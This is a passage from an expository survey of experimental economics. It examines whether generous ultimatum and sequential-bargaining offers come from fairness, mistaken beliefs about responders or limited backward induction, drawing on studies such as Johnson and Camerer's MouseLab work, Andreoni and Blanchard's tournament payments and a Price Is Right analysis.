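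On average, the proposers' estimates differed substantially from the true rates. To see whether these mistaken beliefs guided behaviour, Bellemare and colleagues fitted a model in which a proposer weighs the utility of each split, including any dislike of inequality, by the chance that the responder accepts it. The model predicted choices much better when it used each proposer's own estimates than when it assumed rational expectations. Similarly, Nyarko and Schotter found in 2002 that players' choices in a repeated game with simultaneous moves fitted their stated beliefs better than beliefs the experimenters inferred from past play.

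These results favour the claim that proposers look ahead but misjudge responders. One possible objection is that the Dutch proposers gave their estimates after choosing, and earned nothing for accuracy. Someone who had just offered 5.50 euros might justify it by saying that few people would accept 4.50. Asking first, though, might have changed the offers. Bellemare and colleagues allowed for a link between proposers' preferences and beliefs in their model, and found that proposers who were optimistic about acceptance tended to mind less about having less than the other player. Proposers may be judging responders by how they would react themselves.

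The model's estimates of preferences in the ultimatum game also closely predicted the distribution of gifts when another 260 panel members played the dictator game. This fits the idea that proposers and dictators have similar preferences, and that proposers also allow for refusal, even if inaccurately.

Greiner (2004), in *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games*, repeated and then systematically varied Bolton and Zwick's (1995) impunity game, in which the responder can turn down their own share but the proposer keeps the rest regardless. Almost no responder rejected an equal split, yet proposers behaved as if a considerable proportion of them would.

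A choice can reveal a belief of this kind. In a made-up example, a proposer can either take 4 for certain or propose an equal split that pays 5 if the responder accepts. A proposer who takes the 4 to make more money must expect the responder to refuse the equal split more than one time in five. If responders almost never refuse, that expectation is wrong.

According to Greiner, models of selfish players, social utility (a concern for how payoffs compare) and reciprocity all do not explain this behaviour, even when they allow for random errors. Greiner concludes that subjects "fail to foresee their opponent's decision even for one step" and suggests that they may follow rules of thumb.

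This challenges the best-reply account more seriously than the Dutch estimates do. It is hard to guess how many strangers will accept 3 euros out of 10, but it should be easy to see that nearly everyone will accept half. Still, "fail to foresee" could mean making no forecast or making a bad one. Proposers who never thought about the responder would ignore the risk of refusal, whereas these proposers acted as if the risk were larger than it was. That looks more like a bad forecast, or a rule such as avoiding any option that depends on someone else's consent.

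Another explanation involves no error. People may dislike having their earnings depend on another person's decision, even when they expect that decision to go their way. *Strategic uncertainty aversion in bargaining* (Greiner, 2023), whose title refers to this dislike, returned to the ultimatum, dictator and impunity games. Like risk aversion, the dislike would be a preference, although it can lead a proposer to make the same choices as a mistaken belief would.

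Conte, Güth and Pezanis-Christou found a related pattern in a bargaining experiment where players took turns making offers. When players faced more ambiguity about what the other would do, their choices responded less to the game's rules and payoffs, and their beliefs about the other player were distorted but consistent. Their first-stage choices were related to their second-stage choices, which suggests some backward reasoning. Unlike full backward induction, this reasoning did not require them to work out what would happen at points the game might never reach.

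## Do people reason backwards when they bargain?

A single ultimatum is a poor test of reasoning because the proposer has to think only one move ahead and the selfish solution is also the most lopsided split available. In bargaining games with several rounds, players must think further ahead, and experimenters can design the games so that backward induction predicts a moderate or even equal offer.

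In the usual version, called alternating-offers bargaining, a player who refuses an offer makes the next one, and the pie shrinks with each refusal. If the last offer is refused, both players get nothing, so the last round is an ultimatum game.

Suppose two players are dividing $10, and the amount shrinks to $2 if the second player refuses the first offer. The second player can then claim almost all of the $2, so a selfish first player has to offer about $2 at the start. If the amount shrinks to $5 instead, the selfish offer rises to $5. A proposer who halves the $10 out of habit will offer $5 in both games, while a selfish proposer who reasons backwards will offer about $2 in the first game and $5 in the second.

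Responders have to think ahead too. A responder who wants money should refuse $1.50 if the next round will bring $2, but not if it will bring $1.

### A three-round example

Camerer, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, had players bargain over $5.00, which shrank to $2.50 in the second round and $1.25 in the third. The first player proposes in rounds 1 and 3, and the second player proposes in round 2. Backward induction starts at the end:

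1. In round 3 the first player proposes a split of $1.25. The second player gets nothing by refusing, so the first player can keep the whole $1.25.
2. In round 2 the second player proposes a split of $2.50. The first player can get $1.25 by refusing, so the second player has to offer $1.25 and keeps the other $1.25.
3. In round 1 the first player proposes a split of $5.00. The second player can get $1.25 by refusing, so the first player offers $1.25 and keeps $3.75.

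(These figures assume that indifferent players accept.)

Shortsightedness can lead even a selfish first player to offer an equal split. A selfish player who looks only one round ahead treats round 2 as the last and expects the second player to claim the whole $2.50 there, so the first player offers $2.50. A selfish player who sees only round 1 treats the game as an ultimatum over $5 and offers next to nothing. With two rounds of foresight, the selfish offer falls back to $1.25.

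### The dispute of the 1980s

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985), in *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory*, gave pairs of players 100 pence to divide, with only 25 pence left to divide if the second player refused the first offer. A selfish first player would therefore offer 25 pence. First-time players most often offered half. When the people who had played second then took the first player's role, their offers were around 25 pence.

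According to *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak's survey of these experiments, Binmore and his colleagues interpreted such results to mean that people facing a new problem choose an equal division because it is an obvious and acceptable compromise. In their view, people give it up once they understand the structure of the game, provided they have the chance to learn and enough at stake to pay attention. Binmore's group thought of fairness as a rule of thumb that people keep as long as it produces satisfactory results, and did not claim that it was unimportant.

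This is a bounded-rationality explanation of first offers, and the shift after one change of role supports it. But playing second teaches people what they would accept as well as how the game is structured, so it could have corrected a mistaken belief about responders in people who already reasoned well. The instructions also told subjects that they would do the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings, which may have made low offers feel more acceptable.

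Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz replied with their own two-round games, in which players did not follow backward induction when its outcome was unfair. They concluded, as Zwick and Mak quote them, that subgame-perfect equilibrium "loses all its predictive power when its payoff implications become socially unacceptable". In the 1985 game, the equilibrium gives the second player a quarter of the pie, which people may tolerate more easily than a tenth.

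In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel tested Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, which had started this line of work. They replicated the two-round result and, like Binmore's group, rejected the idea that bargainers split the pie equally. But when they added rounds, backward induction failed to predict the opening offers. The most common offer equalled the pie that would be left in the second round.

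That offer is the equilibrium in a two-round game, but in a longer game it is what a selfish player offers after looking only one round ahead. Neelin and her colleagues' players therefore behaved much like people who use backward induction but don't look far enough ahead. In a two-round game, such people make the same offers as players with perfect foresight, so the two can't be distinguished.

Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, varied the rate at which the pie shrank and found that the equilibrium predicted little. First players did better than second players whether or not the theory predicted it. The most telling evidence came from second players who refused an offer and then asked for less money than they had just turned down.

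For example, a second player might refuse $2.00 out of $5.00 and then propose to keep $1.50 of the remaining $2.50. Even if the first player agrees, the second player gets 50 cents less, though their share rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Ochs and Roth concluded that these bargainers cared about something besides money. They found the same pattern in the data from earlier experiments, and suggested that it might explain why those experiments had led to contradictory conclusions.

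A bargainer who refuses an offer without checking how small the next pie is would also make such a counterproposal, so the pattern alone does not rule out poor foresight. Zwick and Mak report that Ochs and Roth, like Kahn and Murnighan in a similar 1993 study, thought bargainers dislike being treated unfairly and look for the smallest offer the other side will accept, but did not claim that bargainers try to be fair. Zwick and Mak call the debate a draw, since settlements usually fall between the equilibrium and an equal split.

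### Games in which players do press their advantage

Some bargaining games produce very unequal splits, which are hard to explain if people always want equality. Zwick and Mak compare two sets of experiments on games with no fixed last round. Players can't solve these games by reasoning backwards from the end, but the games still have subgame-perfect equilibria.

In the first, by Weg and colleagues (1990), each round of delay reduced the pie's value to each player by a percentage that could differ between the players. Depending on who lost more, the equilibrium gave the first player 91, 60 or 18 per cent of the pie. The average final offers were in the opposite order, and equal payoffs fitted the data well.

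In the second, by Rapoport and colleagues (1990), each player paid a fixed fee for every round. With a pie of 30 shekels, one player might pay 0.10 a round and the other 2.50. In equilibrium, the player with the lower fee gets the whole pie if they move first. With experience, low-fee players generally got about what the theory predicts.

The players were dividing the same kind of pie under nearly the same rules, so a fixed taste for equal splits can't explain both results. A general inability to reason strategically is also unlikely to explain them. Zwick and Mak suggest that bargainers use an advantage only if they can recognise it, and that they regard some sources of advantage as more legitimate than others. The difference between a fee of 2.50 and one of 0.10 is easy to see, whereas working out what a percentage loss implies takes some algebra.

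A third experiment, by Weg and Zwick (1994), comes closer to the ultimatum game. Two players bargained over $20, one paying a fee of $0.10 a round and the other $2.00. In half of the games, either player could also quit, in which case neither got any of the $20 and both still owed their fees up to that point. A selfish player would never quit, so the option should make no difference, but it made a large one. In the third round of practice, when the player with the low fee moved first, that player got at least 80 per cent of the $20 in 59 per cent of the games without the option and in none of the games with it.

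Players with high fees quit in only 4 of 108 games, but the threat of quitting may still have mattered, because the other players asked for less when quitting was possible and so gave them little reason to quit. The other player's power to destroy the pie seems to separate the generous ultimatum proposer from the greedy low-fee bargainer here.

*Bargaining Outcomes as the Result of Coordinated Expectations*, an experimental study of pairs in sequential bargaining, argues that bargainers start with different expectations and gradually settle on a convention, which they sustain by threatening to refuse small but positive offers. If so, a proposer who knows the convention can do well without reasoning backwards.

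### What players look at before they make an offer

All of these experiments infer players' reasoning from their offers. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) also recorded what information players looked up. They played the three-round game solved above, in which the equilibrium offer is $1.25 and an equal split is $2.50.

A computer program called MouseLab hid the size of each round's pie behind a box on the screen. Players could open the boxes as often as they liked, but only one at a time, and the program recorded which boxes they opened, in what order and for how long. Crawford (2015) notes in the lectures *Measuring cognition in economic decisions* that players could not write the amounts down, and that remembering the last game didn't help because the amounts changed from game to game.

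A player using backward induction should look first at the last pie, then go back and forth between the last and the second, then between the second and the first. In principle, though, someone could open all three boxes in any order, memorise the amounts and do the calculation afterwards. To check whether people do this, Johnson and colleagues taught some subjects backward induction and had them play against a computer that would follow the equilibrium. These subjects made offers close to the equilibrium and opened the boxes in close to the predicted order. The training may have taught them the order as well as the reasoning, but the result does show that people can use backward induction without memorising all the amounts first, so the order in which they open the boxes can reveal it.

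Among untrained subjects playing each other, about 10 per cent never opened the box for the last round, and many others did not follow the predicted search order. Subjects whose searches were further from the predicted one also made decisions further from the equilibrium. Crawford describes the population as a mixture of three types: those who treated the first round as if it were an ultimatum game, those who looked one round ahead, and those who looked two rounds ahead, as far as the game requires.

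The 10 per cent who left the last box closed can't have calculated the equilibrium. But a proposer who has decided to offer half of the first pie doesn't need to open the other boxes, so a closed box may mean that the proposer didn't care about the equilibrium, not that they failed to think of it. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenters needed opponents who did not care about fairness.

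### How much of the gap comes from limited reasoning?

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998), the working-paper version of the study, give average offers under three conditions:

| Condition | Average offer | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained players, to other people | $2.11 | – |
| Untrained players, to a robot that they know plays the equilibrium | $1.84 | $0.27 |
| Players taught backward induction, to the same kind of robot | $1.22 | $0.62 |

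If proposers offer people more than the equilibrium amount of $1.25 because they care about fairness or fear an angry refusal, they should offer a robot $1.25, but they offered it $1.84. Johnson and colleagues conclude that theories of social preferences cannot explain their results if those theories also assume that people calculate the equilibrium correctly.

Offers fell by 89 cents in total, from $2.11 to $1.22. Replacing the person with a robot accounted for 27 cents, or 30 per cent of the drop, and the lesson accounted for the other 70 per cent. This fits the working paper's conclusion that limited computation explains most of the departure from equilibrium and fairness explains some.

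Crawford reads the study differently, attributing roughly half of the departure to the wish to punish unfair offers and half to cognitive limits. One could arrive at that split from the matches between trained and untrained players, where offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. Training some of the players therefore lowered offers by 43 cents from $2.11, and going from there to trained players facing robots lowered them by another 46 cents. Counted in this order, reasoning and social motives each account for about half of the departure.

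How the effect divides between the two causes depends on which change comes first, because the causes interact. A trained proposer who faces an untrained person knows that $1.25 is the equilibrium offer but has reason to expect a refusal, so knowing how to reason backwards is less useful than it would be against a trained opponent.

Both ways of counting also assume that offers to robots contain no generosity, though people may carry a habit of fair division into a game where it does no good. They also assume that untrained players understood what the robot would do. Someone who has never heard of subgame perfection may not realize that a robot playing it will accept $1.25. Some of the 62 cents may therefore come from mistaken beliefs about the robot, which the lesson then corrected, or from a wish to please the experimenters.

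The 27 cents are not a measure of fairness alone either, since they include the fear that a real person will refuse.

Looking too few rounds ahead can produce the $1.84 average without any of these complications. If everyone were selfish, 47 per cent looked one round ahead and offered $2.50, and the rest looked two rounds ahead and offered $1.25, the average would be $1.84. This calculation is hypothetical and the real mixture was messier, but it shows that people who think ahead can still make offers well above the equilibrium.

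### Taking backward induction apart

Johnson and colleagues compared offers with the selfish equilibrium. In *A backward induction experiment*, Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues (2002) asked whether players reason backwards, allowing that they may care about each other's payoffs. They split backward induction into two requirements and tested each separately, using one-stage and two-stage games.

The first, subgame consistency, requires people to play the end of a long game as they would play it on its own. For example, if the second stage of a game is an ultimatum over $6, players who reach it should make and accept the same offers as players in a separate ultimatum over $6.

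The second requirement, truncation consistency, concerns the earlier stage. Suppose the second stage earns the first player $2 and the second player $3.50 on average. If we instead ended the game when the first offer was refused and paid the players those amounts, first offers should stay the same, because a refusal would still lead to the same average earnings.

A player who dislikes unequal payoffs can meet both requirements. Binmore and colleagues tested the requirements by comparing two-stage games with one-stage games in which the players received various payments after a refusal, and found that players systematically violated both.

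Inequity aversion therefore does not reconcile the results with backward induction, at least if people care only about who gets how much. Reciprocity might, because someone who enters the second stage after an insulting first offer may be angrier than someone who starts there, and may play it differently without making a mistake. Reciprocity could also explain disadvantageous counterproposals. The experiment rules out the combination of backward induction and preferences that depend only on payoffs, but it does not show which of the two assumptions is wrong.

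*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* fits its model of limited reasoning, called the Quantal Hierarchy model, to some of these games. The model gives each player a stock of reasoning resources, β, and shrinks it by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every further step, so that the resources at step k are

β_k = β × γ^k.

With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a player has 1 unit of resources for the first move, 0.5 for the next and 0.25 for the one after. When a player has fewer resources at a step, the predicted choice there depends less on payoffs and is closer to the player's starting guess. A player with γ = 0 ignores later moves, and one with γ = 1 and unlimited β carries out perfect backward induction.

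The figures below are prediction errors on games that were not used for fitting, so lower is better. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make random mistakes, less often when mistakes cost more, and expect others to do the same, but their reasoning does not get worse with depth. Nash equilibrium here means the standard prediction for perfectly rational players.

| Game | Quantal Hierarchy | Quantal response equilibrium | Nash equilibrium |
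|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 10 to each player after a refusal | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.197 |
| Two stages, 90% of the pie left | 0.040 | 0.084 | 0.198 |
| Two stages, 60% left | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Two stages, 30% left | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.192 |
| Two stages, 20% left | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.196 |

Allowing reasoning to get worse with depth improves predictions most when a large second pie makes the second stage matter. It doesn't improve them when little of the pie is left for the second stage, or in the one-stage game with payments of 10 each, which is close to an ordinary ultimatum game. It does improve them in another one-stage game, with payments of 10 and 60. Both models of error predict much better than perfect rationality, but the comparison includes no model of social preferences, so we can't tell whether a fairness model would have predicted as well.

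### A game show with little room for fairness

Fairness may confuse the results of bargaining experiments, so we can look at games in which there is nothing to share. Some laboratory experiments use abstract game trees or tournament payment, usually for small stakes. *High-stakes failures of backward induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, *Games and Economic Behavior*, 2026) uses the American television show *The Price Is Right*, where the prizes are large.

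In one part of the show, three contestants take turns at a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 from 5 to 100. Each spins once and then chooses whether to spin again and add the second number to the first. The contestant closest to 100 without going over reaches the final, with a chance at prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. Contestants don't divide anything, and they can't punish anyone by refusing to spin.

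The first contestant has to beat two later rivals, and one who thinks only about the next player will stop at 65 when it would be better to spin again. In a rough calculation that ignores bonus prizes and three-way ties, a contestant who stops at 65 beats one competent rival about 40 per cent of the time and two about 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Spinning again takes the contestant over 100 in 13 cases out of 20 but otherwise gives a higher score, and it wins about 24 per cent of the time against one rival and 18 per cent against two.

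Solving the game backwards gives the same answer. The first contestant should stop at 70 or more. The second contestant should stop at 60 or more if ahead of the first.

Klein Teeselink and colleagues collected 10,071 of these games from more than 40 years of the show. First contestants made the best choice 93 per cent of the time and second contestants 96 per cent, but most of the choices were easy. When the first spin was close to the stopping point, the figures dropped to 73 and 80 per cent. In those close cases, first contestants spun again 23 per cent of the time, when the best rate was 49 per cent. Second contestants came much closer, spinning again 40 per cent of the time when the best rate was 46 per cent.

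The mistakes could be expensive. With prizes of $30,000 in the final, a first contestant who stopped at 60 gave up $1,189 on average, and one who stopped at 65 gave up $393. The second contestants' most common mistake, stopping at 55, cost them $55.

Random error explains the second contestants' choices well, but not why first contestants so often stop too early. After a first spin of 60, 65 or 70, they spun again about 25 to 30 percentage points less often than the random-error model predicts. Klein Teeselink and colleagues therefore tried two additions to the model.

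One addition to the model was omission bias, here the tendency to feel worse about losing by going over 100 than about losing to someone else's spin. It improved the predictions for first contestants but worsened those for second contestants, who should have been just as reluctant to risk going over but mostly weren't. The other addition was limited foresight, with some contestants acting as if the next player were the last. This fitted the behaviour of both groups, and adding omission bias as well brought almost no improvement. By this estimate, about 41 per cent of contestants looked only one step ahead.

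Large prizes therefore did not remove the failure, but it became less common over the years. When Klein Teeselink and colleagues divided the years into four periods, the share of decisions made with limited foresight fell from each period to the next, from 65 per cent in the first to 18 per cent in the last. Contestants usually play this game only once, so they may have learned from watching others on television. The percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the producers choose contestants by interviewing audience members, and people on a stage may think less clearly than people at home.

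### From three rounds to one step

Like the second contestant on *The Price Is Right*, an ultimatum proposer has one player left to move after them. Second contestants played fairly well, and even the shortsighted 41 per cent looked one step ahead, which is enough to solve the ultimatum game.

Looking only one round ahead also affects offers differently in the two kinds of game. Over three rounds, a selfish proposer who does this offers $2.50 out of $5.00, because they assume the other player could keep the whole second pie. An ultimatum game has no second pie, so the same proposer offers as little as they think the responder will accept. The lesson in Johnson and colleagues' experiment lowered offers by 62 cents partly by correcting the mistake about the second pie. Ultimatum proposers can't make that mistake, so we can't expect a lesson to lower their offers by a similar amount.

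The game show is an imperfect stand-in for the ultimatum game, though. The last contestant's choice is nearly automatic, since anyone who is behind spins again and anyone who is ahead has already won. An ultimatum proposer has to predict how a stranger will react to a small offer, and the proposers in Greiner's impunity game misjudged the reaction even to an equal offer. People who can calculate one step ahead may therefore still fail to predict how someone else will respond.

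If the players who treated the first round of the three-round game as an ultimatum were selfish and expected a selfish opponent, they would have offered almost nothing. Assuming that nobody offered more than half, the average offer of $2.11 means that at most 16 per cent of proposers could have done that, even if everyone else offered the full $2.50. If more than 16 per cent treated the first round as an ultimatum, some of them must have made generous offers anyway, and their failure to look at the later rounds does not explain why.

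## How do people play when fairness is taken out of the game?

A proposer who splits the pie equally may like equality, fear a refusal or reason badly, and the offer looks the same in each case. Experimenters can narrow down the explanation by changing the game so that a fair offer benefits nobody. If proposers still offer nearly half, fairness can't be the reason, and the cause is probably faulty reasoning or incomplete learning. If offers fall to the minimum, the players could reason well enough all along, and fairness was keeping offers up.

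This logic is easier to apply to responders than to proposers. A responder who still refuses low offers when fairness is no longer a concern is making a mistake. But a selfish proposer should offer the minimum only if responders will accept it, so high offers may just be a cautious reply to responders who still refuse low ones.

Playing against robots in the three-round bargaining game also took fairness out, but proposers there had to look further ahead than in an ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, experimenters have changed the payment rule, changed how the game looks on the page, and replaced the other player with a computer.

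### Paying players by rank

Andreoni and Blanchard (2006), in *Testing subgame perfection apart from fairness in ultimatum games*, changed the payment rule. They recruited 120 subjects from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and ran two sessions of 60. In each session, three groups of ten proposers and ten responders played different versions of the game. In every version, players divided 100 chips, and responders stated the lowest offer they would accept without seeing the actual offer.

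- In the standard game, each proposer met a new responder every round. A chip was worth 5 cents, so the pie was $5.
- In the round robin, each proposer's offer went to all ten responders, and every player earned the average of their ten results.
- In the tournament, players got the same scores as in the round robin, but the experimenters ranked them against the other players in their own role and paid them by rank. The top proposer and the top responder each earned $5, the next $4.25 and the next $3.50. Pay then fell by 50 cents a rank, down to nothing for the tenth.

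Subjects played one round a day for ten days on a website and could revise each day's decision until 2 a.m. Andreoni and Blanchard wanted to give people time to reflect, so that the selfish prediction had the best chance of holding.

Paying players by rank removes fairness from the game because the ten responders share $23.25 a day whatever the proposers offer. A low offer doesn't make the responders poorer as a group, so it gives them nothing to resent. But a responder who rejects it loses money. Suppose nine proposers offer 40 chips and one offers 10. A responder who accepts every offer scores (9 × 40 + 10) / 10 = 37, while one who refuses anything below 20 scores 36, ranks lower and earns less money.

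In a tournament, a refusal can still push a greedy proposer down the ranking and a generous one up. Andreoni and Blanchard considered this but found it hard to see as fairness, since a high offer in that setting is no kinder to responders than a low one.

The tournament differs from the standard game in two ways. It pays by rank, and it matches each player with ten others at once, which makes the result of any offer less risky. The round robin was included to separate these two changes, so comparing it with the tournament isolates the payment rule. The extra opponents mattered little, as responders' demands in the round robin did not differ significantly from those in the standard game.

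### What responders did in the tournament

In the standard game and the round robin, responders demanded about 20 per cent of the pie on average, and this hardly changed over the ten rounds. In the tournament they started at about the same level, but their average demand had dropped below that in the other two games by the sixth round and was about 10 per cent by the tenth. The difference between the tournament and the round robin was significant at the 5 per cent level in one session (p = 0.048) and only at the 10 per cent level in the other (p = 0.092).

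Responders do best to demand zero whatever proposers offer, so the size of their demands measures how far they are from the equilibrium. In the last round, demands were about 20 points with fairness in the game and about 10 without it. Andreoni and Blanchard therefore attribute about half of the departure to fairness and the rest to imperfect learning. Over the last five rounds, fairness accounted for about 40 per cent.

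This split treats everything left over in the tournament as imperfect learning, which could be wrong in either direction. The tournament is harder to understand than an ordinary ultimatum game, and Andreoni and Blanchard warn that this may have slowed learning. Some of the 10 points would then be confusion about the tournament itself, and fairness would account for more than half of the departure in the ordinary game. On the other hand, ranking people may make them want to win in a way the round robin does not, which would lower demands for a reason unrelated to fairness.

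Some of the remaining 10 points may not reflect a real mistake. If every proposer offers at least 30, a responder who demands 20 earns as much as one who demands nothing, and has no reason to change. Only a minority of responders demanded 0 or 1 chip. In one session, usually one in ten did. In the other, the share rose over the rounds but never passed 40 per cent.

Andreoni made a similar comparison in 1995 with a public goods game, in which players choose how much money to put into a shared pot. Kindness and confusion explained about equal parts of the contributions, but confusion fell to about 13 per cent by the tenth round. In the ultimatum game, confusion still accounted for half. Contributions in the ordinary public goods game also moved towards the selfish choice, whereas demands in the ordinary ultimatum game did not. If subjects in the ordinary ultimatum game were learning as fast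 as those in the tournament, they kept refusing offers even though they understood what a refusal cost.

The estimate of one half is often easy to misread because it describes responders. Responders don't need backward induction, so we can't use the estimate to measure how much of a proposer's generosity comes from poor reasoning.

### What proposers did in the tournament

The two sessions had opposite results for proposers. In session 1 the average tournament offer fell to 19.8 per cent of the pie by the last round, compared with 40.3 per cent in the standard game and 39.6 per cent in the round robin. Proposers seem to have noticed that responders were asking for less and lowered their offers accordingly.

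Throughout session 2, the average offer was higher in the tournament than in the other two games. It ended at 49.8 per cent, against 35.4 in the standard game and 39.2 in the round robin, even though responders' demands had dropped to an average of 10.4.

Given those demands, an offer of 35 would have earned proposers more than an equal split. Ten demands averaging 10.4 add up to 104, so at most two of them can have been 35 or more. At least eight of the ten responders would therefore have accepted 35, which gives the proposer an average of at least 0.8 × 65 = 52 chips. An offer of 50 could earn at most 50. The difference of 2 chips is a minimum, and proposers who split equally probably gave up more. If all ten responders had demanded about 10, an offer of 11 would have earned 89.

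Andreoni and Blanchard blame the responders' unpredictability. Average demands over the whole tournament were similar in the two sessions (16.4 and 17.3 per cent), but their standard deviation was 9.8 in session 1 and 17.5 in session 2. As a result, the most profitable offer varied much more from round to round in session 2. The top-ranked proposer's offer was usually close to the most profitable one in session 1, but often was not in session 2. This fits Gale and colleagues' argument that noisy responders make it hard for proposers to learn.

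The noise can explain why offers in session 2 did not fall, but not why they were high from the first round, before proposers had any experience of the responders. An average offer of 49.8 is also odd. If any proposer offered less than half, others must have offered about half or more, and it is hard to think of a selfish or fair reason to give a responder more than half in a contest over rank. Some proposers may have misunderstood the tournament. There were only ten, so two or three confused people could have changed the average a lot.

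The slow pace of the experiment may also have mattered less than its designers hoped. In the standard game, people who had a whole day for each decision behaved much like people who play ten rounds in one laboratory sitting, which counts a little against the idea that proposers make fair offers because they are in a hurry. The slow pace also reduced the experimenters' control somewhat. Subjects could have talked to each other between rounds, and when they forgot to log on (12.5 per cent of decisions in session 1 and 8 per cent in session 2), the experimenters repeated their previous choice. Andreoni and Blanchard found that these repeats had no systematic effect.

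### Other uses of the payment rule

Richard Zeckhauser's 1962 Harvard undergraduate thesis used a tournament, which Andreoni and Blanchard believe was the first in an economics experiment. In 1991, Gary Bolton used tournament pay, which depends on rank, in Ochs and Roth's alternating-offers game. Play moved only partly towards the equilibrium, but bargainers made far fewer disadvantageous counterproposals. Bargainers who made such proposals because they failed to check the size of the next pie would have kept making them when paid by rank, so the drop suggests that many had been comparing their own share with the other player's.

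Experimenters can also keep fairness in the game and use payments to make it conflict with strategic self-interest. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2000) gave the players in a two-stage bargaining game unequal fixed payments, chosen so that as the second pie grew, the offer that equalised total earnings fell while the selfish equilibrium offer rose. Actual first offers fell, as concern for fairness predicts.

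### Drawing the game as a tree

Stahl and Haruvy (2008), in *Subgame perfection in ultimatum bargaining trees*, kept the payments the same but changed how they presented the game. Most experiments describe the ultimatum game in words, as a sum of money that one person proposes to divide with another. Stahl and Haruvy showed it as an abstract game tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and gives the players' payoffs at the end of each path. In a tree for 10 coins, an offer of 2 leads to a fork where the responder picks between a path that gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and a path that gives both players 0.

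With the verbal description, most subjects depart from subgame-perfect play. With the tree, the "vast majority" of behaviour fitted selfish preferences and subgame perfection.

People's success at solving the game tree is the clearest evidence that the ability to solve the ultimatum game is common. The tree has the same moves and payoffs as the verbal game, so it requires the same reasoning, and people who can solve one can solve the other. But they may not try to solve the verbal game when talk of dividing money with another person brings a habit of sharing to mind.

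The result is also hard to explain with simple theories of fairness. In Fehr and Schmidt's model only the payoffs matter, and the tree doesn't change them, so a responder who dislikes getting 2 against 8 should refuse it in the tree as well. If most people stop refusing, their concern for fairness must depend on something other than the payoffs. Stahl and Haruvy conclude that their finding casts doubt on theories that ignore social context.

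Besides removing social context, the tree shows the player every consequence, which may make the reasoning easier. Crosetto and Mantovani (2012), in *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, measured this kind of help in the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or continue while the total payoff grows. In their version, the player who stops at step n gets 4n euros and the other gets n. If the first player continues and the other stops at step 2, the first player gets 2 euros instead of 4. Backward induction from the last of the 12 steps leads the first player to stop immediately.

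The 210 subjects saw the game in one of three formats. One group saw a tree with the final payoffs, another got only the formula for calculating payoffs, and the third saw the gains and losses at each step and had to add them up. None of the groups played the equilibrium, but those with the full tree stopped earliest and so came closest to it. The step-by-step format makes the game look like an exchange of favours, so it should have encouraged reciprocity, yet it produced no more cooperation than the formula did. The tree seems to have brought play closer to the equilibrium by making the game easier to understand.

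Even that effect depends on the game. Crosetto and Mantovani point out that James Cox and Duncan James found the opposite in the same year with a more competitive centipede game, where players stopped earlier when the payoffs were harder to see. An ultimatum game has only one step to work out, so a diagram probably helps less than it does over 12 steps. Some of Stahl and Haruvy's effect may still come from the diagram's help.

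Abstract wording, as opposed to a diagram, usually makes problems harder. Alekseev, Charness and Gneezy (2017), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed experiments that varied the language of the instructions and found that in the great majority of cases meaningful language helped or made no difference. In a well-known logic puzzle, people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Fewer than 10 per cent typically get it right when the cards show letters and numbers, but in one experiment many more did when the rule was about travelling to Manchester by car. If fair offers came from muddled thinking, we would expect removing familiar words to move offers further from the equilibrium, not closer to it. This favours the view that the tree worked at least partly by removing a social cue.

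We don't know what replaces that cue. Alekseev and colleagues note that subjects given an abstract task may supply their own context, and someone looking at a tree full of numbers may treat it as a puzzle with a correct answer. They also describe a Prisoners' Dilemma experiment by Tore Ellingsen and others, in which people cooperated more when the game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when a computer chose the other player's move, so the name apparently mattered because it changed what people expected of one another. By the same reasoning, a proposer looking at a tree may offer little because they no longer care about an equal split or because they expect a responder who sees the same tree to accept, and we can't tell which from offers alone.

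It is also unclear which version of the game is the right one to study, since real bargaining always has a social setting. A person who shares when dealing with people and maximises their own payoff when reading a diagram may have made no mistake in either case.

### Playing against earlier players' choices

In *Ultimatum Game Behavior in a Social-Preferences Vacuum Chamber*, Benndorf, Große Brinkhaus and von Siemens (2021) described the game in the ordinary way but removed the other person from it. Earlier experimenters had shown that responders accept more offers from computers, and a brain-imaging study by Alan Sanfey and others found that responders were less emotionally involved when a computer made the offer. But a computer that follows a fixed program can't adjust to what people learn. Benndorf and colleagues wanted proposers and responders to influence each other as they would in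 an ordinary game, without anyone's choices affecting another person's earnings.

They solved this by running the experiment in nine waves, with new participants each time and 487 in total. In wave 0, human proposers played human responders for ten rounds, dividing 10 euros in whole euros, with no pair meeting twice. In wave 1, human responders faced computer proposers that repeated, round for round, the choices of wave 0's human proposers. In wave 2, human proposers faced computer responders that repeated the choices of wave 1's human responders. The waves alternated in this way up to wave 8.

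The instructions told participants that a computer simulated the other role, that its behaviour matched that of people in earlier sessions, and that their own choices would not change anyone else's pay. Participants also had to say whether they could affect other participants' earnings. They received a euro if they answered correctly and a correction if they did not.

Responders chose their demand before learning the offer, so the game was simultaneous and had no later stage to which subgame perfection could apply. Benndorf and colleagues used a related test, trembling-hand perfection, which keeps only equilibria that survive a small chance of the other player choosing anything by mistake. A demand of 5 fails this test because a proposer might mistakenly offer 3, and the responder would lose 3 euros for no gain. The surviving equilibria are the familiar ones, in which the proposer offers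 0 or 1 and the responder demands the same.

They expected offers and demands to fall until the players reached the equilibrium. Responders would demand less because they had no reason to punish a computer. The next proposers would discover this and offer less, the next responders would lose money if they demanded more than those offers, and so on.

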